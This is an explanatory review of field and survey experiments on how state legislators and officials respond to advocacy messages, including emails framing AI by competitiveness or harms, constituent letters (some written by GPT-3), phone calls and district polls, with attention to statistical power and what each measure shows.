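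Two groups will also respond alike if the message affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked how often this had happened. They removed 23 comparisons that they considered placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable, and pooled similar ones within each study. The share of comparisons with a significant difference between elites and the public rose to 23 percent after correction. But only 28 treatments had significantly affected the public, and only 30 had significantly affected elites. The two groups differed significantly in 43 percent of the treatments that affected the public and 63 percent of those that affected elites.

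These last figures probably exaggerate the gap. Picking out the treatments with a significant effect on elites tends to select cases where chance inflated that effect, which also inflates the difference from the public. The original 12 percent probably understates the gap, because many of the studies had 50 elite respondents or fewer. With 25 in each of two groups, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 40 percentage points or more, so it would usually miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points. Kertzer's comparison is therefore good evidence against the idea that officials think in some wholly different way, but weak evidence that a particular message would move them as much as it moves voters.

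Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 before he adjusted for demographic differences and from 0.76 to 0.90 afterwards. Some of the apparent effect of holding power may therefore come from elites being older, richer or better educated than the average voter.

Elites may also differ from the general public in their views on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Those with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference for safety, and a stronger preference for government regulation over self-regulation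 by companies. They were not officials, but many legislators would fit the description. Someone who has only survey data from the general public on an AI message should at least check whether it worked on respondents who resemble legislators.

Experiments with politicians on other subjects also give some support to substitution. In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) ran five experiments on fair political competition with about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Some of the experiments changed only whether the respondent's own party held the majority. Politicians and citizens were about equally willing to bend the rules for their own side, but politicians looked more principled than the public when the questions were abstract. If officials answer questions about AI in the same way, they will differ from voters more on statements such as "AI should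 be carefully managed" than on a choice between two actual bills, so researchers comparing the two groups should probably ask about the bills.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, provides the best evidence that officials change their minds. The study tested whether American state and local policymakers update their positions when they see expert evidence. One design compared officials who saw the evidence with others who did not, and a second compared the same officials' answers before and after they saw it. In both, officials moved towards the evidence. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the published analysis and got almost exactly the same results. They describe the findings as showing that officials of both parties updated, whichever way the evidence pointed.

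This is evidence that argument can change politicians' positions, but the finding may not carry over to the catastrophic-risk frame. Expert evidence on an ordinary policy usually concerns something researchers have observed, such as what happened where a government tried it. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the evidence consists of arguments and estimates. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. An official could accept that number and conclude either that AI needs strict control or that it will most likely be fine.

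### Why officials may respond differently to AI

Party positions are probably the biggest problem with using voters to stand in for legislators. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology in how people responded to their statements, and in the seven-country experiment left and right had similar preferences about AI rules. State legislators were already further apart over formal regulation in 2021, and a Republican president has since told states not to regulate AI. A Republican legislator who changes her mind after reading an alarming headline may have to explain it to colleagues, donors and primary voters, while a Republican voter can do so without anyone noticing. Jacobson and colleagues studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how a new issue becomes partisan. The more partisan AI becomes, the less useful tests on voters will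 be for understanding legislators.

Legislators' expertise seems a smaller problem for AI than for older issues. On taxes or roads, a legislator may know far more than the average voter and so be harder to persuade. On AI, more than half of local officials felt poorly informed in 2022–23, and the public knew little as well. In Battiston's control group, only 24 percent correctly said that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction. But these averages don't describe the few legislators who specialize in technology and write most of the bills. They have heard the arguments about extinction many times, so a paragraph in a survey is unlikely to change their views much, even if it persuades the typical legislator.

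Officials also have to think about re-election. An argument that doesn't persuade a legislator may still matter to her if she believes it will stir up her voters. Officials could therefore be more responsive than the public to messages about jobs and children, or less responsive to messages about extinction, whatever they privately think of the evidence. But they may misjudge their voters. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that elites underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organizations. If officials make the same mistake about AI, a message could shift public opinion without legislators realizing it.

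Finally, people who know that researchers are studying them may adjust their answers. Members of the public may do this too, but an anonymous respondent on a paid website has nothing to lose by rating the risk of extinction at 5 out of 5, whereas a legislator may worry that the answer will leak. She could play down a fear that sounds like science fiction or exaggerate her concern to seem responsible, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Asking the same question before and after a message makes the problem worse because it makes the purpose obvious. This is a good reason to trust Lee's finding more, since it appeared in both designs. Guntermann and Lenz's results also offer some reassurance. Differences between elites and the public were about as common in studies that questioned elites in person as in other studies, even though in-person interviews prevented staff from answering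 for them and meant the interviewer knew who they were.

An experiment that showed the same AI messages to officials and voters in the same month would answer much of this directly. Local officials are the most practical group to start with, since the 2022 and 2023 surveys each collected about 500 complete responses. If 500 officials were split between an extinction message and a message about present harms, the experiment could detect a difference of about 12 points in support for regulation. That is nearly twice the largest shift in demand for intervention that Battiston and his colleagues found among voters, so the experiment would detect only a large difference between the two messages.

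## Emails about AI sent at random to state legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, ran the most direct randomized test so far of how legislators respond to different descriptions of AI. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Each email had a link to further reading and an invitation to a webinar they hosted that December on AI for state legislators. The researchers registered their plans in advance, then recorded which offices clicked a link, signed up for the webinar and attended it.

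### The six emails

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Three used a competitiveness frame and three a harms frame, which Schiff and Schiff call an ethical frame. For each frame, one email contained a story, one contained expert information and one contained a description of the think tank.

| | Competitiveness frame | Harms frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Growing rivalry between the United States and China | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams |
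| Expert information | Neutral facts on AI's economic and geopolitical effects, with a fact sheet | Neutral facts on AI's social and ethical effects, with a fact sheet |
| Background (control) | A description of the think tank, with a link to its website | The same, with an ethical emphasis |

Detroit police arrested Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. One frame used his case as its story, and the other used the rivalry with China.

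Schiff and Schiff had good reason to expect facts to work better than stories. AI is a technical subject, and governments have responded to it by setting up task forces, paying for fellowships and bringing in specialists from universities and companies. A legislator who knows little about AI might well prefer a fact sheet to an anecdote.

### What a 30 percent rise means

Narratives raised engagement at least as much as expert information did. Compared with the background emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives by 34 percent, according to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. In a later blog post, Schiff and Schiff put the increase from narratives at 30 percent. Engagement covers clicking through to the story or fact sheet, registering for the webinar and attending it.

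The abstract and the blog post give only the relative increase in engagement. The absolute increase depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. The table shows the number of extra offices for three possible engagement rates in the control group.

| Control offices that engage | With expert information (+28%) | With a narrative (+34%) | Extra offices per 1,000 from a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
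| 4% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 68 |

The control rate was probably not much below 4 percent. If the six groups were of equal size, each strategy went to about 2,450 offices, and a 28 percent rise from a lower rate would have been hard to tell from chance. But the rate may not have been far above 4 percent either. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Purtle's team emailed state legislators about childhood adversity in spring 2021, only about 3 percent clicked the link. If the AI emails did about as well, a story led one or two more offices in every hundred to respond.

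That gain can still be worthwhile, since an email costs almost nothing to send. But the gain is much smaller than "30 percent more engagement" suggests, and an advocate would be wrong to read the figure as 30 more offices in every hundred.

The control emails also gave readers less to click on. The Williams email linked to the story, while the background email linked only to the think tank's website. Some of the 28 and 34 percent may be due to a page about AI being more interesting than an organization's home page. Webinar registration is a fairer comparison because all six emails offered the same event.

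### Frames and parties

Schiff and Schiff conclude that economic and ethical framings engaged legislators equally, regardless of party. They had not expected similar engagement with the two framings, because so much policy debate treats AI mainly as a tool of innovation.

Any difference between the frames was too small for the experiment to detect, which doesn't show that they were equal. Suppose 10 percent of control offices engaged, so that the average across all six emails was about 12 percent. With roughly 3,700 offices per frame, the minimum detectable effect would be about 2 percentage points. If one frame had drawn 10 percent more engagement than the other, the experiment would probably have missed it. At a control rate of 4 percent, it would probably have missed even a 15 percent advantage. To show that two frames are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand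 how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out a difference that large.

At a control rate of 10 percent, narratives outperformed expert information by 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The best estimate makes "just as effective" a fair description, but the data are also consistent with narratives being somewhat less effective.

Party differences are harder still to detect. Testing whether the China email works better on Republicans than on Democrats means comparing two differences, each based on half the sample. That doubles the minimum detectable effect to about 4 percentage points, or a third of average engagement, at a control rate of 10 percent. The experiment is good evidence that Republicans did not strongly prefer one frame and Democrats the other in 2021, but it provides little evidence about milder preferences.

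The 30 percent rise came from adding a story or facts. Every email had a frame, including the background ones, so the experiment can't show whether talking about China, or about wrongful arrests, gets more attention than talking about AI in general.

Each frame also had only one story, and the stories differed in more than their frame, since one was about a contest between countries and the other about a named man. If people respond more readily to individuals, as fundraisers often assume, the Williams story's focus on one man may have hidden a weakness in the harms frame. A fairer test would use several stories for each frame, some about individuals and some not.

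### Which states responded

Offices in high-capacity legislatures, which have long sessions and plenty of staff, engaged much more than offices in part-time legislatures. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more with both stories and facts.

Schiff and Schiff could not assign legislators to states at random, so these two findings are correlations. An obvious explanation for the capacity result is that an office needs someone to read its email. This is a problem for groups that rely on mass emails, because the offices most likely to respond already have the most help.

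The finding about prior laws is harder to interpret. Jacobson and colleagues list 19 measures specifically about AI, which 12 states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most promoted the technology, set up a study or built government expertise, and only six regulated it. Legislators in the other 38 states may have been more curious because the subject was new to them. But the 12 states differed from the rest in many other ways. They included California, New York and Illinois, whose large professional legislatures should have engaged more if capacity were all that mattered.

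### Attention and agreement

In their blog post, Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as "at least as persuasive as expert information". But they measured clicks, registrations and attendance, which don't show that anyone changed their mind. For example, an aide to a senator who opposes all AI regulation might register for the webinar to hear what the other side is planning.

*Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* describes a small pilot in Canada's Northwest Territories, in which researchers emailed 20 policymakers a link to a website where they could sign a public pledge. Some of the emails included stories of women whom government policies had helped or harmed. Seven policymakers (35 percent) clicked the link but none signed, so a researcher who recorded only clicks would have called the emails a success. The pilot is weak evidence about how often clicks lead to signatures,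 because even if a third of people who click usually sign, there is about a 6 percent chance that none of seven would.

### No email about catastrophe

None of the six emails warned of human extinction or loss of control, so the experiment offers no direct evidence on the catastrophic-risk frame. The harms emails are a poor substitute because Williams's arrest had already happened to a named man and a sceptical legislator could look it up, whereas a warning of extinction concerns something that has never happened.

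An email about extinction would probably have stood out in 2021, and might still. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who studies state AI laws, said that legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem, even though public debate sometimes turns to extinction or mass unemployment. An unusual message may get more clicks because it is unusual, so a test that measured only clicks could make the catastrophic-risk frame look stronger than it is.

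Adding the frame to the original design would be easy. With three frames, each would go to about 2,450 offices. If 12 percent of offices engaged on average, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 2.6 percentage points between any two frames. They would need another measure, such as a short survey or a request for a position on a bill, to learn whether readers agreed with the message.

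### Why the same emails might work differently in 2026

Schiff and Schiff sent their emails about a year before ChatGPT came out. Many of the legislators who opened them had probably thought very little about AI. That is no longer true, so earlier exposure to the same messages (pretreatment) could now shrink the emails' effect.

The effect that an experiment measures is an average over people with different histories:

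measured effect = share new to the message × effect on them + share already exposed × effect on them

A story might raise engagement by 4 points among offices that have never heard it and have no effect on the rest. The measured effect would then be 3.2 points if 20 percent of offices had already heard it, and 0.8 points if 80 percent had. With 2,450 offices per group and a control rate of 10 percent, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.4 points, so the experiment would usually find an effect in the first case and none in the second, even though the story works equally well on offices that haven't heard it.

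A null result in 2026 would therefore be ambiguous. Legislators might ignore the Williams email because wrongful arrests don't interest them, or because they heard about his case years ago and it has already shaped their views. In the second case, the argument would have worked before the experiment began, so the experiment would not measure its effect.

Exposure and the number of AI bills have both grown since then. Parinandi's study of state bills covered 2018 to 2022, and by August 2025 he considered it dated. The 2021 results weakly suggest pretreatment, since offices in states without AI laws engaged more, but other differences between the states could explain that.

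Legislators who hear more about AI won't necessarily click on fewer emails about it. In 2021 an email about AI was a curiosity for most offices, but a legislator with an AI bill in her committee now has a practical reason to open one and may welcome a good fact sheet. She may also have already picked a side, which would make her harder to persuade. Engagement could therefore rise while the effect on opinions falls, which is another reason to measure them separately.

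Pretreatment can also distort a comparison between frames. Suppose nearly every legislator has heard that America must beat China, but far fewer have heard a serious argument about losing control of AI. A test in 2026 might then find a larger effect for the catastrophic-risk frame because the competitiveness frame had its effect earlier. That result would still be useful to an advocate choosing the next email to send, but it would not show that the catastrophic-risk frame is stronger for an audience new to both.

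Party politics could change the direction of a response as well as its size. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the parties could work together on early AI bills partly because nobody yet knew which party owned the issue. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists coordinated and AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. In 2021 a Republican legislator could read about wrongful arrests or China without thinking of any party position on AI. Now that a Republican president has warned states against regulating AI, she may read either email as an attempt to win her support for one side of that dispute. The similarity between the two parties' responses is probably the 2021 result least likely to hold today.

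### Plain emails and personal stories

Only one experiment has tested emails about AI on legislators in this way, but researchers have run many similar trials on other subjects. Those trials show how well a tactic that works in one mailing carries over to the next, though they can't show how legislators respond to AI.

Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025), in *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers’ attention to climate change*, tested three common advocacy tactics: an appeal to social norms, an emphasis on numbers, and emotional language. They ran four trials, each with between 6,642 and 7,620 participants, and counted clicks on a climate fact sheet. In all four, the plain control message got more clicks than the messages that used these tactics.

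The evidence is mixed on whether alarming messages reach legislators better than dull ones. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which emotional and threat-based language made legislators more likely to open research sent by email. Whether alarm helps may depend on the subject. A legislator may delete a climate warning because such warnings are familiar, while a threat she has not heard before might hold her attention. Nobody has tested that explanation. If it is right, the catastrophic-risk frame would become less effective as it became better known.

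The results for personal stories depend on whose story the sender tells. Elizabeth Long and her colleagues at Penn State emailed fact sheets about substance use to federal and state policymakers in five randomized trials, with 5,946 to 11,212 emails in each. Some emails had no story, some told the sender's own story, and others told someone else's (Brennen 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). In the first two trials, policymakers clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when senders wrote about their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In later trials, emails with someone else's story did no better than emails without a story, and sometimes did worse. Long suggests that policymakers may find it inauthentic when senders tell someone else's story.

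Brennen's summary leaves out a difference between opens and replies in the fifth trial. According to the abstract of *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers’ engagement* (2024), both kinds of story drew more replies than the control email, whoever sent them, but only emails from the story's subject were opened more often. An email telling someone else's story could therefore seem ineffective to a researcher who measured only opens and effective to one who measured only replies.

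The recipients were also unusual because Long's team chose policymakers who had already championed the issue through statements, social media posts or bills. Such people may respond warmly to someone in recovery, but an indifferent legislator might not.

### Local data and economic costs

Purtle and his colleagues tested whether legislators pay more attention to evidence about their own state and its budget. In March and April 2021 they sent two emails about adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse and neglect, to more than 6,000 state legislators. One version gave national figures, another gave figures for the legislator's own state, and a third added what child maltreatment cost that state's public services. The table shows the share of legislators who opened each email.

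| Version | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 20.9% |

Purtle and colleagues report that legislators' offices opened the first email 42.6 percent more often when it included costs than when it gave state figures alone. They seem to have divided the gap between the two open rates by their average. The usual method, dividing by the lower rate, gives an increase of 53 percent. The absolute difference is about 8 percentage points.

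Only Democrats responded to the costs. In the first email, 28.4 percent of Democrats opened the version with costs and 19.3 percent opened the one with national figures. Among Republicans, the open rates were 17.4 and 17.8 percent. The version with only state figures seemed to put Republicans off, as only 11.3 percent opened it.

This is the opposite of what legislators said they wanted in a 2017 survey. Legislators, especially Republicans, rated economic evidence and local relevance as extremely important. Asking legislators which AI arguments they find useful therefore can't replace sending them the arguments and measuring how they respond.

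The higher opening rate had no measurable effect on what legislators did next. Around 2 to 3 percent clicked through to the policy brief, with no significant difference between versions. Only 16 asked for a consultation after the first email and 22 after the second. The phrase "economic impact" in the subject line probably led more legislators to open the email, but its contents were no more effective than those of the other versions. Other tests that compare subject lines for AI messages are likely to find the same pattern.

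Even the effect on opening is less certain than it appears in the table. Purtle and his colleagues assigned whole states to each version to keep legislators in the same building from forwarding different emails to each other. This left only 50 units to compare, and legislators in one state tend to behave alike. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimates barely changed but were no longer statistically significant. For the first email, the data are consistent with anything from nearly halving the odds of opening to multiplying them by more than two and a half, compared with the version that used national figures. The party difference comes from the analysis without this adjustment, so it is suggestive at best.

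The researchers detected opened emails with a tiny invisible image, which some email systems block. Blocking would make all the open rates too low, but it should affect every version of the email about equally.

### Changing what legislators say in public

The SCOPE trial comes closer to measuring influence. In the SCOPE programme, researchers write short fact sheets and email them to legislators under their own names. Scott and colleagues studied the offices of state legislators on health committees, randomly assigning 3,034 to receive the programme and 1,016 to receive nothing. From spring 2020 to March 2021, the treated offices got up to 75 emails on the pandemic and related problems, and could reply to the researcher who wrote each one or arrange a meeting.

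The outcome was what legislators posted on social media. Legislators in the treated group published 24 percent more posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. Posts with technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, rose by 67 percent, and posts with concepts from research rose by 28 percent. Posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the emails simply made legislators more enthusiastic about science.

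A public post commits a legislator more than a click does. But Scott and his colleagues searched for key phrases, and a phrase like "data shows" can appear as easily in a post against masks as in one for them. The trial is good evidence that sustained contact changes how legislators talk, but not that it changes what they support.

SCOPE also compared a whole programme with sending nothing, so it can't show whether the fact sheets, the repetition or the personal contact produced the effect. For advocates on AI, the most useful detail is probably the scale. It took up to 75 emails over about a year to produce a 24 percent rise in a certain kind of language, in the middle of a pandemic, among legislators whose committees dealt with health. Schiff and Schiff sent each office one email about a subject that most of them could safely ignore, which was unlikely to change many positions.

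### Do stories always work?

Schiff and Schiff advise people who work on AI policy not to underestimate the power of stories, but their results support a narrower claim, that a story gets about as much attention as a fact sheet.

The think tank's email about Robert Williams told someone else's story, the kind that did badly in the substance-use trials by Long and her colleagues. The AI experiment probably had a different result because of its control email. Long's control emails came with a fact sheet, so her trials tested whether a story adds anything to facts. The AI control email had neither a story nor facts about AI. The fairer comparison is between the AI story and the AI fact sheet, and there the story had no clear advantage. Together, the trials suggest that legislators prefer an email with some substance to one about the sender, and that adding a story to the substance may help or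 hurt.

Stories can also divide legislators by party. Purtle and his colleagues describe a survey experiment in which fictional stories about people affected by childcare policy raised support for it among Democratic legislators and lowered it among Republicans. This is more worrying for advocates than slightly fewer clicks, because the experiment measured support for a policy. A test that reported only the average might have found no effect. A story about a wrongful arrest could divide legislators in the same way, because it involves policing, and the parties were already far apart on the use of AI in policing in 2021.

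Much of the belief that stories influence policy comes from famous successes. In Australia, Clare Oliver campaigned against tanning beds before she died of melanoma in 2007, and every state and territory later banned them for people under 18. The systematic review *Using narratives to impact health policy-making* includes her case, and its evidence on whether stories lead governments to adopt policies consists of eight case studies and one biographical study. Oliver's story may well have been decisive, but researchers seldom write case studies of moving stories that changed nothing, so a collection of successes can't show how often stories work.

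The substance-use results suggest an inexpensive experiment on AI messages. Half the offices could get the story of the arrest from a think tank and the other half from Williams himself. Nobody can write from experience about an AI catastrophe. But in some of Long's successful emails, researchers explained why they had chosen their subject, and an AI researcher who has come to fear the technology could write a similar email.

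## Letters and calls from constituents

Unlike think tanks, constituents can vote against a legislator, so advocacy groups put much of their effort into getting them to write and call. Researchers have compared the replies these messages get and, in a few cases, tracked how legislators later voted. The experiments below concern subjects other than AI, such as voter registration, smoking and bullying, so they apply to AI risk only by analogy.

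### How an audit works

In a constituent-contact audit of AI frames, researchers might write three versions of a letter asking a state legislator for her position on an AI bill. The versions would differ in a single passage, with the same sender's name, length and request. In one, the sender warns that AI could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. In another, the sender describes a wrongful arrest, and in the third, the sender warns that China could take the lead. The researchers would randomly assign each office one version, usually within sets of similar offices, such as Republicans in the same chamber, so that the groups start out alike. They would then send the letters, wait a fixed time, and compare the share of offices that replied in each group.

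If all 7,355 state legislators got a letter and about 17 percent replied, this audit could reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points between two frames.

Most audits have varied the sender instead of the argument. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) reports that Daniel Butler and David Broockman emailed 4,859 requests for help with registering to vote to state legislators in 44 states. They signed some as "Jake Mueller" to suggest a white sender and others as "DeShawn Jackson" to suggest a Black sender. Legislators replied to 60.5 percent of the emails from Mueller and 55.3 percent of those from Jackson. With about 2,430 emails per name, the margin of error on that 5.2-point gap is roughly 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

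The average also combined opposite reactions. White Democrats were 6.8 percentage points more likely to answer Mueller, while non-white Democrats were 16.5 points more likely to answer Jackson. An audit of AI frames could miss a similar split if it reported only the average.

### What a reply measures

A reply shows that someone in the office thought the letter worth answering, but not that the legislator agreed with it or even saw it. An office may send a courteous form letter even if it finds talk of extinction absurd, or log an email and never reply even if it shares the worry.

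Reading the replies helps, but comparing only the offices that replied can mislead. If the extinction letter gets fewer replies but a larger share of them support the bill, the letter may have persuaded some offices, or it may only have discouraged sceptical offices from replying. The safer measure is the share of all offices sent each letter, including those that never answered, that wrote back in support.

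Reply rates also depend heavily on what the sender wants. An office can easily answer a request for help with voter registration without committing the legislator to anything. A letter demanding the legislator's position on abortion is harder to answer, and the office may reasonably ignore it.

### Letters written by a language model

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran an audit that varied whether a person or a machine had written the letter. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and had it write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators, about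 five each, some written by students and others by GPT-3.

To look like ordinary correspondents, the researchers made up names from common first names in Social Security Administration data and common surnames in Census Bureau data, and phoned about 30 offices beforehand to ask how much email they received, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). Offices replied to 17.3 percent of the human-written letters and 15.4 percent of the AI-written ones.

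The headline is slightly overstated, because offices did treat the two kinds of letter slightly differently. The reply rate was 1.9 percentage points lower for AI-written letters than for human-written ones, or 11 percent lower in relative terms. If each kind made up half of the emails, that gap is more than four times its standard error. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. AI letters did slightly better on education, though not significantly so, and worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about 4 points at most. Each issue had around 2,700 letters of each kind, so even where the rates were almost identical, the true difference could be about 2 points.

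Kreps and Kriner used the reply rate to measure credibility, assuming that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message. That is reasonable on average, but the measure misses some suspicion because a suspicious legislator may still reply. One AI letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father, and the legislator wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the sender's name.

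The students' letters were also fake, since no student was a constituent of all 7,200 legislators, so the experiment compares two kinds of invented letter. Letters from real constituents, who mention the local school or the road that floods, might have drawn more replies than either kind. The table compares these reply rates with those from the registration audit and from a similar audit, also described by Magee, in which Matthew Mendez and Christian Grose asked 1,871 legislators whether voters needed a driver's license.

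| Letter | Varied feature | Reply rates |
|---|---|---|
| Help with registering to vote | White or Black name | 60.5% and 55.3% |
| Question about ID, in English | White or Latino name | 50.4% and 44.3% |
| Question about ID, in Spanish | White or Latino name | 12.8% and 10.3% |
| Opinion on a policy issue | Human or AI writer | 17.3% and 15.4% |

Reply rates vary far more between the rows than within them. The studies differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that an audit using letters about AI would get few replies to those that express an opinion.

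None of the six issues was AI, and the study provides no evidence on whether a warning of catastrophe works better than other messages.

### When offices doubt their mail

When the experiment ended, the researchers told all the legislators about the study and its deception, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. This may have made later audits harder to run. Several legislators then explained what had made them suspicious. Some ignored emails that didn't identify the sender as a local constituent. Others knew their districts so well that they didn't answer unfamiliar names. A legislator from a less affluent district said his constituents "write like they talk", so he had treated the more formal letters as spam.

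Distrust among legislative offices shrinks the differences an audit can find, just as unopened emails do. If half of all offices distrust a letter and ignore it whatever it contains, a 6-point difference between two AI frames falls to 3 points. Researchers can't make up for that by writing to more offices, because there are only about 7,400 state legislators.

The problem would be worse if aides' doubts about whether a real voter wrote a letter depended on its frame. Advocacy groups hand out form letters about extinction, so an aide may assume that an extinction letter is part of a campaign and that a letter about a local wrongful arrest is from a real voter. The harms frame would then get more replies in the audit only because aides thought those letters were more likely to come from real voters.

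Legislators can no longer rely on errors like the single father named Rebecca to spot machine-written letters, because current language models are much better than GPT-3. Machine-written prose also doesn't prove that the sender is fake, since a real constituent can ask a chatbot for help with a letter. Offices will probably rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a verified address or a meeting. Researchers running audit experiments could fake addresses too, but recruiting real constituents seems better.

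People may also write less if they expect offices to distrust them. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment on this, in which some American adults would learn how language models can produce political letters and then say whether they still intended to contact their representatives.

### From a few messages to a vote

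Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, has run two experiments that linked constituents' messages to recorded votes. He worked with coalitions that were already campaigning for a bill, and they gave him permission to study their efforts (MSUToday, 2023).

Bergan tested an email campaign by a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The experiment randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or control group, and software sent supporters' emails only to the treatment group. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an average of three emails per legislator and a 20-percentage-point increase in support for the bill, measured by two pivotal votes.

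An effect of about 20 points is surprisingly large for three emails. If the two groups had 60 members each and the legislature was evenly divided, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. It is probably smaller than the estimate, because significant results from small studies usually overstate the effect. But three emails are a lot for a New Hampshire legislator, who represents only about 3,000 people. The same proportion in a US House district would be around 760 emails.

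Bergan suspected that phone calls would work better than emails, based on research showing that personal contact is far more effective than email at getting people to vote. His conclusion is reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009).

Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested the effect of calls in 2011 on a Michigan bill that would require schools to have an anti-bullying policy. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a student who had killed himself after an assault. Bergan and Cole assigned each of the state's legislators either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned voters in the chosen districts, told them Matt's story, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. If they agreed, the firm immediately put them through to the legislator.

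Legislators assigned to receive any calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote. Some legislators were already supporters, so the researchers grouped them by party, chamber, district, past vote on bullying and sponsorship of the bill, then randomized within each group. They also adjusted the results for past voting. With 148 legislators, half of them in favour anyway, an unadjusted comparison would have a margin of error of at least 16 points, too large to distinguish a 12-point effect from zero.

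The estimate for calls is lower than the one for emails, but both are so imprecise that this says nothing about which works better.

Bergan (2015) also reported that calls beyond the first batch made no difference and that calls worked about equally well on different kinds of legislators. The evidence for both findings is weak because the sample was small. If the four groups were the same size, each had 37 members, and a comparison of 22 calls with 65 could reliably detect only a gap of about 32 points. Detecting a difference between the parties would require a gap of more than 40 points without adjustment. The results show at most that 65 calls were not enormously better than 22.

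Other evidence also suggests that volume counts for little. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on their responses on prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The proposed reason is that one more email now costs almost nothing to produce, so legislators look for signs that they can trust it. This is compatible with the Michigan result if legislators take a few calls as a sign that somebody cares but suspect that a flood of messages was produced with software.

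The Michigan calls also provide little evidence about framing, because the moving story went to the voters. The legislator's office heard a name and a short request to support the bill, perhaps with whatever the caller chose to add. The fact that constituents called may have changed votes, even without any new argument about bullying.

### Sending legislators a poll of their district

Calls and letters come from people who feel strongly, so a poll gives a legislator a better idea of what other constituents think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in the summer of 2008 about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

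The direction of the effect depended on what the poll showed, as one would expect if legislators were using the information. Simply comparing yes votes in the two groups could have missed the effect, because votes gained from legislators who learned that their districts supported a bill may cancel out votes lost from those who learned that their districts opposed it.

The main worry is spillover, in which treated legislators influence colleagues in the comparison group. A member who receives a poll may mention it to a colleague who didn't. If that colleague also changes his vote, the difference between the groups shrinks and the experiment understates the total effect. In 2014 Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data, assuming that legislators with similar politics share information, and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large as the original estimate.

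Coppock later found that a coding error had made all legislators equally similar to one another. His correction, *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017), gives a best estimate that indirect exposure reduced votes for the bill by 15 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 32.5-point decrease to a 20-point increase. He concluded that there was not enough evidence of spillover. Under the same model, the interval for the direct effect also includes zero, running from a 62.5-point decrease to a 17.5-point increase. These results don't refute Butler and Nickerson, who asked whether votes moved towards district opinion, but they show how imprecise estimates from one small legislature can be.

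Advocates sometimes cite the older, larger figure for spillover as a reason to brief a few legislators and let word spread. They should stop.

### Why a specific bill and a near vote may matter

Showing legislators polls of their constituents doesn't always influence them. In the dashboard experiment by Kalla and Porter, legislators who looked up their constituents' opinions were no more accurate about them afterwards. The New Mexico legislators got numbers on proposals that they were about to vote on, while the dashboard was a general resource with no deadline. Legislators may be more likely to use and remember a poll when they must soon vote on the issue. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment has varied the timing while keeping the information the same.

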